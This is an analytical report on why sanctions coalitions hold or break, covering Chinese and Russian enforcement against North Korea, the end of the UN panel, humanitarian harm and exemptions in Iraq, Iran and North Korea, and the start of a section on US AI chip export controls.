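Resolution 1718 followed North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006 and banned trade in heavy weapons. After the second test, in 2009, Resolution 1874 widened the arms embargo and set up a panel of experts. These early measures hardly affected ordinary trade. From 2016 the Council limited and then banned coal exports, and it also banned exports of seafood, textiles and other goods. The last resolution, 2397, passed unanimously in December 2017. According to UN News' *Security Council further tightens sanctions against DPR Korea*, the resolution gave countries up to 24 months to send home North Koreans earning money there. It also capped North Korea's imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year.

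How much the sanctions hurt North Korea depended on China, which accounted for about nine tenths of its trade. *Sanctions are an important tool in China's North Korea diplomacy*, an essay from the Danish research institute DIIS, recounts that Beijing opposed economic sanctions before 2006 but then supported new ones after each nuclear test. China sometimes added pressure of its own. It stopped selling oil to North Korea for four months in 2009 and in three separate months of 2013, when it blamed technical problems.

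DIIS counts another stoppage, of five months, after the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un had his uncle executed in December 2013, but that one is doubtful. Brown points out in *UN Sanctions Continue to Devastate North Korean Trade* that China has left its crude oil sales to North Korea out of its published figures since 2014, so a zero in the statistics doesn't necessarily mean that the oil stopped. Even without this stoppage, the pattern suggests that China was already using sanctions to manage a difficult ally, and easing them when North Korea behaved better.

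### The year China enforced

China enforced the sanctions most strictly from early 2017 to early 2018, according to *China's Evolving North Korea Strategy* (2018), a chapter in the annual report of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. Chinese traders told a researcher writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that they first saw the authorities crack down on smuggling in the first half of 2017. The government reassigned many local officials who had ignored it.

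Brown's figures from Chinese customs show a steep fall. The totals for 2017 follow from the percentage changes he gives.

| Chinese customs figures | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Imports from North Korea | about $1.6 billion | $195 million |
| Exports to North Korea | about $3.0 billion | $2.01 billion |
| Exports of electrical machinery | $338 million | $7.7 million |
| Exports of other machinery | $268 million | $7 million |

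China normally sold North Korea about 6,000 trucks a year, but only 20 in 2018. The figures leave out smuggling and about $200 million a year of crude oil. Brown thinks smuggling replaced only a small part of the lost trade.

The sanctions cost China very little. Its recorded trade with North Korea in 2017 was about $4.7 billion, roughly 0.1 percent of its foreign trade. The gain from trading with the target, *G* in the condition for staying in a coalition, was therefore close to zero, and China's decision depended on how it thought sanctions would affect its security.

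In 2017 the United States and North Korea seemed close to war, which could have sent refugees into China and destroyed the state that separates it from American troops in South Korea. The commission judges that China cared more about avoiding war and instability than about ending the nuclear programme. North Korea also embarrassed China's president, Xi Jinping, by testing a missile in May while he was hosting a forum on his Belt and Road investment programme, and a nuclear device in September just before he was to address a meeting of the BRICS countries. DIIS gives particular weight to the murder of Kim Jong Un's half-brother in February 2017, which it thinks led China to suspend coal imports for the rest of the year.

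American pressure worked partly through the fear of war. Washington could also threaten Chinese banks, and the commission urged Congress to ask the US Treasury for a list of those it might penalise. It is hard to say how much the threat to banks mattered, because it coincided with other pressures. China still kept control over oil. Katzeff Silberstein, in *China's Sanctions Enforcement and Fuel Prices in North Korea*, finds that Beijing enforced the sanctions fairly strictly overall but raised and lowered fuel supplies largely to suit its own security priorities. This suggests that China was pursuing its own policy more than obeying American threats.

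### The summits of 2018

In March 2018 President Trump accepted an invitation to meet Kim. An article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, dates the peak of the pressure campaign to the day his acceptance was announced. Later that month Kim went to Beijing and met Xi for the first time since either had come to power. They met twice more by June.

Chinese enforcement apparently loosened within weeks. Sources in 38 North's *Shockingly, China’s sanctions enforcement on North Korea eases after the summit* said that North Korea had stopped withdrawing workers from China and sent some new ones, while its trading organisations had resumed smuggling iron, chemicals and seafood. Later that year, the commission also found that China had eased enforcement despite promising to keep the sanctions intact until North Korea disarmed, according to Lincoln Daily News' *China appears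 to relax North Korea*.

The customs figures are weak evidence against this. Recorded imports stayed very low throughout 2018, but importers do not declare banned coal or seafood as North Korean, so the figures would have stayed low even if China had let the trade continue as smuggling. They are good evidence that China formally kept the bans in place.

Several sources suggest why China relaxed its enforcement of the sanctions even though enforcing them was a small burden. Revere (2019), writing for the Brookings Institution, describes growing concern in Beijing that the talks would leave China out and that North Korea was drifting away from it. *The China-North Korea Strategic Rift* (Frohman, Rafaelof and Dale-Huang, 2022) reaches much the same view with about two more years of evidence. It says that North Korea had reportedly called China its "thousand-year enemy" in 2018 and had expressed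 willingness to accept American troops in South Korea for the long term. According to the paper, China broke its UN commitments and increased both legal and illegal trade to keep North Korea dependent. DIIS adds that China also wanted to reward North Korea for halting its tests and to gain a bargaining chip in its trade war with the United States.

None of these motives is enforcement fatigue, since China had enforced strictly for only about a year, at little expense. By the spring of 2018 North Korea had stopped testing and talks had begun. That was most of what China wanted from sanctions, and further pressure put China's influence at risk.

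### From relief proposals to a veto, 2019–2022

Because of the reverse veto, China and Russia could not lift the sanctions without American consent, so they first sought agreement to ease them. On 16 December 2019 they proposed ending the bans on North Korean exports of seafood, textiles and statues, and easing the rules on infrastructure projects and overseas workers. A specialist quoted in *U.S.-led pressure fractures as China, Russia push for North Korea sanctions relief* (Smith, 2019) saw Russian economic interests in the parts on railways and labour. The deadline for sending North Korean workers home fell the same month. The United States called the proposal premature, though its ally South Korea had also been willing to ease some sanctions as part of a deal.

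In October 2021, China and Russia circulated another draft resolution to ease sanctions, arguing that North Korea's steps towards disarmament deserved a response. It never came to a vote. Davenport judged that the United States would almost certainly have vetoed it (*China, Russia Propose North Korea Sanctions Relief*, 2021).

In 2019 an analyst told Smith that another nuclear or intercontinental missile test would probably make China and Russia reconsider. North Korea resumed testing intercontinental missiles in 2022 and launched one on 25 May. The next day China and Russia vetoed an American draft resolution that would have tightened the sanctions. The other 13 Council members supported it. This was the Council's first split over North Korea since it began punishing the country in 2006, according to DW's *China, Russia veto new UN sanctions on North Korea* (2022).

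The United States first wanted the draft to halve the oil cap, but settled for cutting it by a quarter after other members worried about the effect on ordinary people, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Yesterday’s Vote on a Sanctions Resolution* (2022). The draft would also have banned cruise missile tests and put the Lazarus Group, a team of hackers, on the sanctions list. China and Russia offered to support a statement instead of a resolution, but apparently never circulated a text, and they seem to have stayed away from the last round of negotiations.

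In 2017 Russia and China voted for new sanctions in response to North Korea's missile tests. North Korea was testing missiles in 2022 too, but by then relations among the permanent members had deteriorated, and Russia had invaded Ukraine three months before the two countries vetoed new sanctions. Russia probably did not cast its veto in exchange for weapons, because the shell deliveries that the West later blamed for its behaviour began more than a year afterwards.

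### Russia's need for shells

Until then Russia had almost no commercial reason to defend North Korea. Brown puts Russia's 2018 trade with North Korea at less than one percent of China's. The war in Ukraine changed that, because Russia was using up artillery shells quickly and North Korea could supply them.

The fullest public account is the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), the first report of a group that eleven states later set up to replace the UN panel. It relies heavily on intelligence from those states, all of which oppose Russia's invasion of Ukraine. According to one of them, North Korea began sending munitions to Russia in September 2023 and had shipped more than 20,000 containers by the spring of 2025. It also sent at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024 and more than 11,000 soldiers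 late that year. Russia in turn is believed to have supplied air defence systems, electronic jamming equipment, and battlefield data that made North Korea's missiles more accurate.

Estimates of the number of shells vary. One member state says Russian ships carried up to 9 million rounds in 2024. The Open Source Centre, a research group, estimates 4.2 to 5.8 million between August 2023 and March 2025, but it counted fewer types of ammunition. The weapons themselves are better documented. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that examines weapons found on battlefields, identified North Korean missiles in Ukraine from their parts. One had a mark that may show it was made in 2024.

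For Russia, then, *G* rose from almost nothing to supplies it needed for a war. The penalties for leaving, *F*, were much less of a deterrent than before because the United States and Europe had already imposed heavy sanctions on Russia over the invasion.

The UN panel had begun to investigate the arms shipments when its mandate came up for renewal in early 2024. Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024) describes the negotiations. Russia wanted the sanctions themselves to expire unless the Council renewed them every year, which would have let it end the regime with one veto. China wanted the panel to produce fewer reports and the sanctions committee to approve each one before the Council saw it. The United States offered a review of the sanctions by April 2025, a confidential midterm report and less frequent Council meetings. According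 to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*, it refused the yearly expiry and accused Russia of insisting on "completely unacceptable conditions".

On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. China had supported an annual review of the sanctions but abstained, so the panel would have survived if Russia had abstained too.

Russia told the Council that the panel no longer did its job and that the sanctions had failed while burdening ordinary North Koreans. Five other members, including France and Japan, linked the veto to Russia's purchases of North Korean arms, and *Russia's Veto* (2024), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, agrees. The timing supports this view. In April 2024, shortly before the mandate ended, three of the panel's experts visited Ukraine and reported that a missile that had hit Kharkiv was North Korean. But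 Russia probably wanted more than to escape scrutiny. China's proposal to give the committee control over reports would have been enough to suppress such findings, and Russia was also asking for a way to end the sanctions.

In June 2024 Russia and North Korea signed a strategic partnership treaty in which each promised to help the other if attacked. In April 2025 both acknowledged the deployment of North Korean troops, which North Korea justified under the treaty. Russia had gained a wartime ally, whereas the governments that tired of the embargo on Iraq had mostly been waiting for contracts and debt repayments. By July 2026, according to Security Council Report, Russia and North Korea were close to finishing their first road bridge across the border.

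### Eleven states outside the UN

Eleven states set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States. They combine information from their governments with public information such as satellite images and ship-tracking data. Before publishing its third report, the team warned 35 countries about North Korean workers on their territory and gave them a chance to respond. It published the replies that contained new information.

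The new team can report more freely than the UN panel could. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* explains that China and Russia had members on the panel and could keep violations by their own companies out of its public reports. They have no such power over the team. But their absence also makes the team's findings easier to dismiss as Western propaganda than findings that Chinese and Russian experts had argued over and then accepted. The team often credits a finding only to "an MSMT participating state", so outsiders cannot tell which government supplied it or check how that government knows.

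The monitoring team also has no UN mandate, so governments may ignore its questions. 38 North expects most neutral governments to do so rather than appear to side with the West. Multinational companies are more likely to heed the team because they fear American penalties. In August 2026 some Council members still felt that the team lacked the authority of a body the Council had created. The team's own members seem to agree that it is second best. Their joint statement, reposted in Mr. Sanctions' *September 16, 2026* (2026), urged the Council to restore the panel to its old strength and structure.

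The panel published 20 reports between 2010 and 2024, most of them covering the sanctions as a whole. The team has published three in about two years, which is roughly the panel's pace, but each covers a single subject: military cooperation with Russia (May 2025), cybercrime and IT workers (October 2025) and overseas labour (September 2026).

New sanctions followed the third report. The European Union added three people and four entities to its list on 12 October 2026, according to The Korea Times' *EU adds 3 individuals, 4 entities to N. Korea sanctions list* (2026). On 28 October the United States sanctioned ten people and one entity over schemes in which North Korean IT workers defraud American companies, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*. Australia also imposed sanctions that month. In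 Global Affairs Canada's *Joint Statement on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea (DPRK) Sanctions* (2026), the eleven states and the EU said these decisions built on the team's reporting.

The team can therefore supply evidence that its members use to impose sanctions under their own laws. Those sanctions can freeze money in Brussels or New York, but unlike a new UN listing, they place no duty on a Chinese factory or a Russian ministry. 38 North had also warned that members might go easy on China to protect their trade with it. The third report names China as the host of most of the workers, but the joint statement in October doesn't mention China, though it mentions Russia repeatedly.

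North Korea's foreign ministry replied within days that time would prove the sanctions "doomed to go bankrupt", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

### Workers, ships, coal and stolen cryptocurrency

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were working abroad and earned their government $450–800 million in 2025. The government takes 80 to 90 percent of their wages. Between 20,000 and 70,000 of them work in China, and 15,000 to 30,000 work in Russia, which disguises many of them as students. Some build military drones in Russian factories.

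Excluding China and Russia, the total is only 600 to 1,280 workers. The UN panel wrote in March 2024 of more than 100,000 workers in about 40 countries, and the team now suspects at least 17 countries of hosting them. The two counts may use different methods, so the number of host countries has not necessarily fallen. Still, the ban on North Korean labour seems to be holding fairly well outside the two permanent members that want it eased.

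The highest estimate of the number of workers is nearly three times the lowest, and the earnings estimates do not closely match the worker estimates. Dividing the lowest earnings estimate by the lowest number of workers gives about $12,600 per worker, and dividing the highest by the highest gives $7,900. Both are more than the $7,500 a year that the team reports for an average worker in Russia, and wages in China can be much lower. IT workers, who can earn up to $10,000 a month, may explain the gap. The estimates may also come from different governments that used different assumptions.

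Sanctioned goods are moving too. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) reports on a study by the Seoul-based Citizens' Alliance for North Korean Human Rights and Data Desk, a British research group. They counted large ships in satellite pictures of five North Korean ports and found 783 in 2019 and 3,756 in 2025. The count covers every kind of cargo ship, including those on lawful business, and may include the same anchored ship more than once. It would also rise if satellites photographed the ports more often. Nampo, the main coal port, accounts for about four fifths of the increase, which suggests that coal contributed to it but does not show how much.

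South Korea's intelligence service estimates that North Korea exported about 1.5 million tons of coal in 2025, possibly with forged papers that described it as Russian. A South Korean lawmaker released the figure, and the method behind it is not public. The Citizens' Alliance calls the estimate a "bare minimum", because at 39,000 tons a ship it amounts to fewer than 40 voyages in a year. If the estimate is right, the trade has recovered only partly, to a fifth of the 7.5 million tons a year that the Council still allowed in late 2016, before it banned coal exports.

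Russia supplies oil to North Korea. From 2018 onwards, the UN panel found every year that North Korea had exceeded its annual cap of 500,000 barrels, so the breaches began before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Open Source Centre and the BBC used satellite pictures to count 43 arrivals of North Korean tankers at a terminal in Russia's Far East between March and October 2024. They estimated that the tankers carried away more than a million barrels, though the total depends on how full the ships were. Official reports to the sanctions committee showed only about 300,000 barrels for the whole year.

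North Korea's largest known source of illicit money is cryptocurrency theft, which requires none of these ships or workers. By outside estimates, its hackers stole more than $2 billion in 2025. Investigators trace stolen coins through public transaction records and attribute thefts based on the hackers' methods, so they can misattribute a particular theft. The total also values the coins at the time of the theft, and North Korea receives less after paying the people who convert them into ordinary money. Even so, the total is more than the $1.6 billion or so that China paid for North Korean goods in 2017, before the trade bans took full effect.

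North Korea can steal money without a trading partner's consent, but other governments can make that money harder to spend. Listing the Lazarus Group would have obliged every UN member to freeze its assets. China and Russia vetoed the listing in May 2022, two months after a theft of more than $600 million that investigators had linked to the group.

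## Humanitarian harm, exemptions and over-compliance in the three campaigns

When Russia ended the North Korea panel in 2024, it told the Security Council that the sanctions burdened ordinary North Koreans. The claim had some merit, but Russia was also buying North Korean shells.

Civilian suffering can weaken a coalition in two ways. It can persuade officials and voters who supported the sanctions that success is not worth the harm, which lowers *V*, the value of success in the condition for staying in a coalition. It can also give a government that already wants to leave a respectable reason to do so. The government's opinion of the sanctions stays the same, but the suffering reduces the reputational damage from leaving, which is one of the penalties in *F*.

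Both kinds of government make the same arguments in the Council, so it helps to look at those with little to sell. According to MERIP's *Willful Blindness* (2010), most complaints about the humanitarian effects of the Iraq sanctions came from elected members of the Council, and not only from countries that wanted oil contracts. This supports the first route, although Iraq also gave oil allocations to some elected members.

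### The dispute over child deaths in Iraq

In August 1999 UNICEF published a survey of 24,000 households in central and southern Iraq, which indicated that deaths of children under five had risen from 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. UNICEF's director said that 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. Many people took this hypothetical comparison as a count of children whom sanctions had killed.

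MERIP's *UNICEF Establishes Blame in Iraq* (1999) records the reactions to UNICEF's findings on child mortality in Iraq. Iraq's UN representative spoke of genocide. The US State Department pointed out that child mortality had fallen in the Kurdish north under the same sanctions, and credited the UN, which ran the relief programme there. UNICEF replied that the programme was too new to explain the difference. The north had also received about two thirds of the $1.2 billion in aid that reached Iraq between 1991 and 1996, though only 3.5 million of the country's 22 million people lived there, so aid came to roughly $230 a person in the north and $22 elsewhere.

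Both sides were probably explaining a difference that largely did not exist. Dyson and Cetorelli (2017) conclude in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* that Saddam Hussein's government rigged the survey. UNICEF supervised the northern part directly, but the Iraqi government supplied the interviewers for the centre and south. Three large surveys after the 2003 invasion found no sign of a huge, lasting rise in child deaths.

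| Source | Deaths under five per 1,000 births, before sanctions | During sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| International Study Team, 1991, all Iraq | 43 | 128 (January–August 1991) |
| UN food agency survey, 1995, Baghdad | 33 | 245 |
| UNICEF, 1999, centre and south | 56 (1984–1989) | 131 (1994–1999) |
| UNICEF, 1999, Kurdish north | 80 (1984–1989) | 72 (1994–1999) |
| Surveys of 2004, 2006 and 2011, all Iraq | slightly lower than in 1991 | about 40 (1995–2000) |

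Researchers who surveyed Baghdad in 1995 estimated that sanctions had killed 567,000 children. When one of them returned in 1996 and 1997 with foreign supervisors and a Jordanian interviewer in each team, many mothers did not confirm the deaths reported in the first survey, and some of those deaths turned out to have been miscarriages or stillbirths. The correction drew much less attention than the original estimate.

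The Geneva International Centre for Justice (GICJ), a campaign group, disputes that the 1999 data were false. In *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*, it objects that UNICEF's staff knew about the risk of manipulation and that an independent panel found no problems. But a panel that reviews procedures can miss answers invented in the field, and GICJ does not explain the three later surveys.

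Those surveys also have a weakness, because they asked women to recall deaths from years before, and older women tend to leave some out. The organisers of the 2004 survey suspected so much under-reporting that they sent interviewers back to every household. Even so, for the 1999 figure to be right, all three surveys would have had to miss about two thirds of the deaths. The evidence that child mortality did not double is therefore strong. It is less certain how the government falsified the data, and Dyson and Cetorelli leave open whether this happened during the interviews or when clerks entered the answers.

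The survey made the sanctions harder to defend, but the coalition had begun to split before it appeared. France and Russia had been dissenting since 1994, and Denis Halliday resigned as head of the UN's humanitarian work in Iraq in 1998, the year before the survey. His successor, Hans von Sponeck, resigned in 2000 and continued to call for the Council to separate humanitarian questions from arms control. According to MERIP, Arab governments had justified the embargo to a hostile public as respect for international law, and evidence of suffering made that argument much less persuasive.

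In 2010 Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, used the figures for the opposite cause. He told Britain's Iraq Inquiry that child mortality had fallen from 130 per 1,000 to 40, and credited the removal of Saddam Hussein.

### What remains established about Iraq

Hunger in Iraq is better documented than deaths. The Independent Inquiry Committee (the Volcker inquiry) commissioned eight researchers to assess the Oil-for-Food Programme's effect on Iraqis and summarised their results in *Management of the Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005). By 1994–1995 food supplies had fallen below 2,000 calories per person per day. In the centre and south, the share of young children too short for their age, a sign of long-term malnutrition and illness, rose from about 18 percent in 1991 to more than 30 percent in 1996.

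After the programme's food began to arrive in 1997, supplies rose to between 2,500 and 3,000 calories per person per day, and by 1999 the share of stunted children had fallen to about 22 percent. The researchers estimate that 360,000 fewer children were malnourished in 2000 than there would have been without the programme. The diet stayed poor in vitamins and minerals, and medical equipment arrived sporadically.

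The inquiry's researchers could not say how many lives the programme saved. They put the additional deaths of children under five at up to 68,000 for 1991–1995. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* gives this figure alongside a rival estimate of 380,000 to 480,000 for 1991–1998, which used the UNICEF survey. The two estimates cover different years and start from different baselines. The inquiry's researchers thought that 85 of every 1,000 children were dying before the war, whereas the UNICEF survey gave 56. If the later rate was 131, using the higher baseline alone reduces the excess from 75 deaths per 1,000 to 46. Dyson and Cetorelli's later surveys point to a lower rate throughout and only a slight rise in 1991.

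Sanctions were one of several causes of this harm. Income per person had already fallen by 57 percent between 1980 and 1988, during the war with Iran, according to *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq*. Bombing in 1991 wrecked power stations and water treatment and sewage plants, and the embargo then kept out many of the parts needed to repair them. The Iraqi government refused supervised oil sales for years, was slow to distribute medical supplies and would not order special food for mothers and small children. It also introduced a rationing system that FAO, the UN's food agency, credits with preventing famine. The rations gave the government another way to control the population.

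In March 1999, the Security Council's own humanitarian panel sensibly concluded that outside factors had not caused all the suffering in Iraq, but that Iraqis would not have been so deprived without the prolonged sanctions and the effects of war.

### An exemption that started new arguments

Sarah Graham-Brown wrote in MERIP that the Council had created Oil-for-Food mainly for fear that some members would otherwise call for an end to the sanctions. The exemption soon caused disputes. Any member of the sanctions committee could put a hold on a contract while it asked for more information. Joy Gordon, who studies the ethics of sanctions, reported in MERIP that after the mid-1990s only the United States and Britain did so, and that the United States placed 90 to 95 percent of the holds. In August 1999, holds covered about $500 million of goods, most of it for telephones, electricity, water and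 sanitation. GICJ puts the total at more than $5 billion by mid-2002.

Washington's reason for blocking civilian goods was that they can have military uses. Surgeons need atropine for operations under general anaesthetic, for example, but soldiers can inject it as an antidote to nerve gas. Some caution was reasonable because Iraq had used chemical weapons, but blocking goods was harder to defend when, as Gordon reports, UN weapons inspectors had already judged them safe.

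The later campaign against Iraq's oil surcharges also reduced relief. As oil sales fell, billions of dollars in humanitarian contracts lost their funding.

### Medicine for Iran

In Iraq a government could block a shipment. In Iran private firms did so, although American sanctions permitted the sale of food and medicine.

Suppose an importer in Tehran orders €1 million of a cancer drug from a European manufacturer in late 2019. The manufacturer's lawyers first have to find out who owns the importer and whether anyone on an American sanctions list has a stake in it. Because Iran is a small market, some manufacturers would give up at this point. If this one goes ahead, it needs a carrier and an insurer. The insurer must check the ship, its owner and the port operator, for a small premium.

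The last step is payment, for which the importer's bank gets euros from Iran's central bank, which the United States had placed under counter-terrorism sanctions that September. A European bank might earn €5,000 from the transfer and spend €8,000 checking the documents, so it would lose money even if it were certain to face no penalty. If the supplier, insurer and bank each have a 70 percent chance of agreeing, the order succeeds about one time in three.

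In February 2020 the US Treasury issued a licence that again allowed humanitarian trade involving Iran's central bank. In the same month Switzerland opened a payment channel for Swiss-based sellers of food and medicine. Companies gave detailed information about their customers and deliveries, and in return the Treasury assured the participating bank in Geneva that it could handle the payments. A trial in January had covered cancer and transplant drugs worth about €2.3 million, more than INSTEX ever delivered, but few transactions followed. The channel reduced the bank's fear of penalties, but Iran still had to find money it could move to Switzerland.

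Over-compliance is only part of the problem. Sanctions also cut Iran's oil income and weakened its currency, so a drug can cost too much even when an exemption makes it legally available.

Studies of Iranian patients mostly find this kind of strain. *Direct and indirect effects of economic sanctions on health*, a 2024 review, reports that people with multiple sclerosis paid more out of pocket and that rehabilitation specialists were concerned about the price of artificial limbs. Esfandyar Batmanghelidj argues in a chapter of Gordon's *Humanitarian Consequences* (2025) that over-compliance disrupted wheat imports and caused or worsened food insecurity among the poorest Iranians.

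Most of this research cannot separate the effects of sanctions from those of Iran's own economic policies. *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems* (Pintor, Suhrcke and Hamelmann, 2023) reviewed 185 sources on several countries, 31 of which met its main criteria. Only one used a quasi-experimental method, a comparison designed to imitate an experiment.

Majdzadeh (2026), in *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm*, finds no clear break in Iran's life expectancy coinciding with major changes in sanctions. He also cites a study he contributed to, which covered 28 indicators over twenty years. It found no stable effect on many of the main mortality measures, but it did find repeated pressure on the supply and price of medicine and on the continuity of treatment. Families and hospitals may have absorbed much of the damage before it showed up in deaths.

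### Aid to North Korea and the closed border

Resolution 2397 of 2017 banned the supply of machinery and most metal goods to North Korea. An aid agency bringing in a water pump, a steel pipe or a refrigerator for vaccines therefore needs an exemption from the sanctions committee. The agency submits a list of items, quantities, suppliers and routes, and any of the committee's 15 members can delay approval by asking a question. Some early applications took weeks and others months. In August 2018 the committee published guidance on what to submit, and approvals generally became quicker. But approval lasted only six months at first, so an agency whose supplier or shipper was late might have to apply again.

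UN agencies also had trouble moving money. The Council put North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank on its sanctions list in 2017 but expressly allowed aid payments through it. The foreign bank that had handled the agencies' transfers over-complied and stopped them, so the agencies had to bring in cash and cut back their work.

The exemptions cover aid but not the economy that feeds most North Koreans. Hazel Smith points out in Gordon's volume that food imports are legal but sanctions reduce fuel supplies, farm production and the means of distributing food. In the same book, C. Yoonhee Ryder, Edward Ham and Kee Park argue that the sanctions undermine North Korean health care much as the earlier sanctions did in Iraq.

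Any particular shortage after January 2020 is much harder to blame on sanctions, because North Korea had closed its border to keep out COVID-19. Its recorded trade with China fell by about four fifths that year, although the Council had imposed no new sanctions. The last foreign UN staff left in March 2021. Aid that the committee had already approved could not get in, and the committee extended the validity of its exemptions to nine months. The government's border closure, not the approval process, caused most of the delay.

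The fairest period for judging the sanctions is 2018 and 2019, when the full trade bans were in force and the border was open, although a poor harvest in 2018 complicates the comparison. The sanctions also made the border closure more harmful, because a country already short of fuel and spare parts was less able to feed itself once the border closed.

### Estimates of deaths worldwide

The most widely discussed recent estimate comes from Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025), in *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality*, published in The Lancet Global Health. They compared 152 countries between 1971 and 2021 and estimate that unilateral sanctions by the United States and the European Union caused 564,258 deaths a year in 2012–2021, with a 95 percent range of 367,838 to 760,677. That is about 3.6 percent of all deaths in the sanctioned countries, and the total is similar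 to some estimates of how many people die in wars.

The researchers estimated these deaths by giving more weight to unsanctioned countries that resembled the sanctioned ones, measuring the remaining difference in death rates and multiplying it by population. Across all types of sanctions, mortality among children under five was about 9 percent higher. The gap appeared only after sanctions began, which supports the claim that sanctions caused it. Economic sanctions raised infant mortality by about 6 percent in the first three years and by more than 10 percent from the seventh year on. If that is right, the humanitarian case against a sanctions campaign gets stronger in the same years that its members are tiring of it for other reasons.

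Rodríguez himself explains the main objection in Gordon's volume. Governments that attract sanctions often also run their economies badly, and the harm from bad policies may build up over time, as harm from sanctions would. The researchers tried to address this by measuring how far a country's votes in the UN General Assembly differ from those of the United States and Europe, since such differences make unilateral sanctions more likely but should not affect health directly. But a government that opposes the United States may also run its hospitals differently. The results mostly held up when they controlled for trade and economic policy, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

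Data quality is also a concern, because many poor countries do not register every death and researchers rely on UN estimates instead. After the Iraqi deception came to light, the UN raised its estimate of Iraqi life expectancy in 2000–2005 from 57 years to 70. Majdzadeh's point about Iran is also a reason for caution in applying the average to any one country.

The headline number is of little use for judging the campaigns against Iraq and North Korea, because the study counts sanctions as unilateral only if the UN has none on the same target. It found no statistically significant effect for UN sanctions, though Rodríguez and colleagues warn that this result does not rule out a serious one. Earlier work by Jerg Gutmann and colleagues, which Majdzadeh cites, associated UN sanctions with a loss of 1.2 to 1.4 years of life expectancy. The evidence that broad economic sanctions cause deaths is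 good, since 30 of the 31 earlier studies that Rodríguez surveyed found harm to living standards, but the exact death toll is much less certain.

### Standing permissions

Until 2022, aid workers under most UN sanctions regimes had to ask for permission or risk their payments being treated as a breach. Resolution 2664 of December 2022 created a general humanitarian exemption from UN asset freezes. The United Nations, the aid groups that work with it and their contractors may now make payments and supply goods for humanitarian purposes even if a listed person or body is involved. Fourteen Security Council members voted for the resolution and India abstained. For the sanctions on Al-Qaida and Islamic State, the exemption initially applied for only two years, but in December 2024 the Council extended it indefinitely.

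The United States issued matching standing licences, which allow a whole category of transactions without a separate application. A *comfort letter* is narrower, with a government assuring a particular bank or company that a planned transaction will not lead to penalties.

A standing licence means an aid agency does not have to apply for permission, and a comfort letter reassures its bank, but neither requires the bank to accept the business or makes a small transfer profitable. Resolution 2664 covers asset freezes but not trade bans, so the water pump for North Korea still needs the committee's approval. As a UN measure, the resolution does not change American sanctions on Iran, for which the Treasury's own licences matter more.

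Cuba's experience suggests that legal permission alone does not lead companies to trade. US law has long allowed sales of medicine to Cuba, subject to conditions. A chapter in Gordon's volume reports that Cuba's state importer approached 65 American companies in the first seven months of 2021. Fifty-six did not reply and three refused. The figures come from the Cuban side, and some companies may simply have doubted that Cuba could pay. But the response is roughly what one would expect if firms weigh a small profit against a lot of trouble. The Swiss channel for Iran had similarly modest results.

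### Do exemptions keep a coalition together?

Exemptions probably helped to prolong the embargo on Iraq. Washington made concessions when support for the embargo was slipping. *Invisible War*, Times Higher Education's review of Gordon's book of that name, reports that she found it conceded only as much as it needed to limit embarrassment or shore up that support. The embargo lasted eight years after the Council created Oil-for-Food, and in 2002 the Council voted unanimously for the plan that freed most civilian goods from committee approval. Nobody can know what would have happened without the programme, but a coalition already divided in 1994 would have found it hard to defend an embargo under which food supplies were still falling.

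But the programme could not restore agreement. Opposition in the Council grew between 1997 and 1999, even as food was arriving and malnutrition was falling. Some opponents had other reasons that better relief could not address. The holds were especially damaging to agreement with those who were sincerely worried about civilians, because each hold linked a shortage of pumps or medicine to a named government's objection. Slow exemptions can turn concern about sanctions in general into anger at the primary sender.

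In 2019 China and Russia proposed lifting the bans on North Korea's seafood and textile exports, and faster approval of aid would not have affected those bans. Russia's 2024 veto came more than a year after Resolution 2664. After 2018, exemptions had little to do with whether the coalition against Iran survived, because European governments had already left it and their companies obeyed the sanctions out of fear. Exemptions are worth having because they help people, but they are most likely to keep a member in a coalition if it still wants the sanctions to succeed.

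## AI chip controls, 2022–2026: the nearest existing AI case

Since October 2022 the United States has limited China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and Japan and the Netherlands have partly followed. As in the campaigns against Iraq, Iran and North Korea, the country leading the effort needs other suppliers to give up sales for years. Restrictions on AI chips do not cause hunger, so the governments that apply them argue mainly about lost business and how strict the controls should be.

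Unlike the sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea, the chip controls are meant to keep the coalition ahead of a rival by denying it a valuable technology. They enforce neither an agreement that China signed nor a Security Council resolution. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* quotes Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, as saying of China in December 2023, "No way are we going to let them catch up". China regards the controls as illegitimate. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington told the United States to stop "politicising" and "weaponising" trade and technology.

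### Why a few suppliers are enough

American companies, above all Nvidia, design the leading AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of them. TSMC prints the circuits with machines from the Dutch company ASML and uses other equipment from Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make much of the fast memory the chips need.

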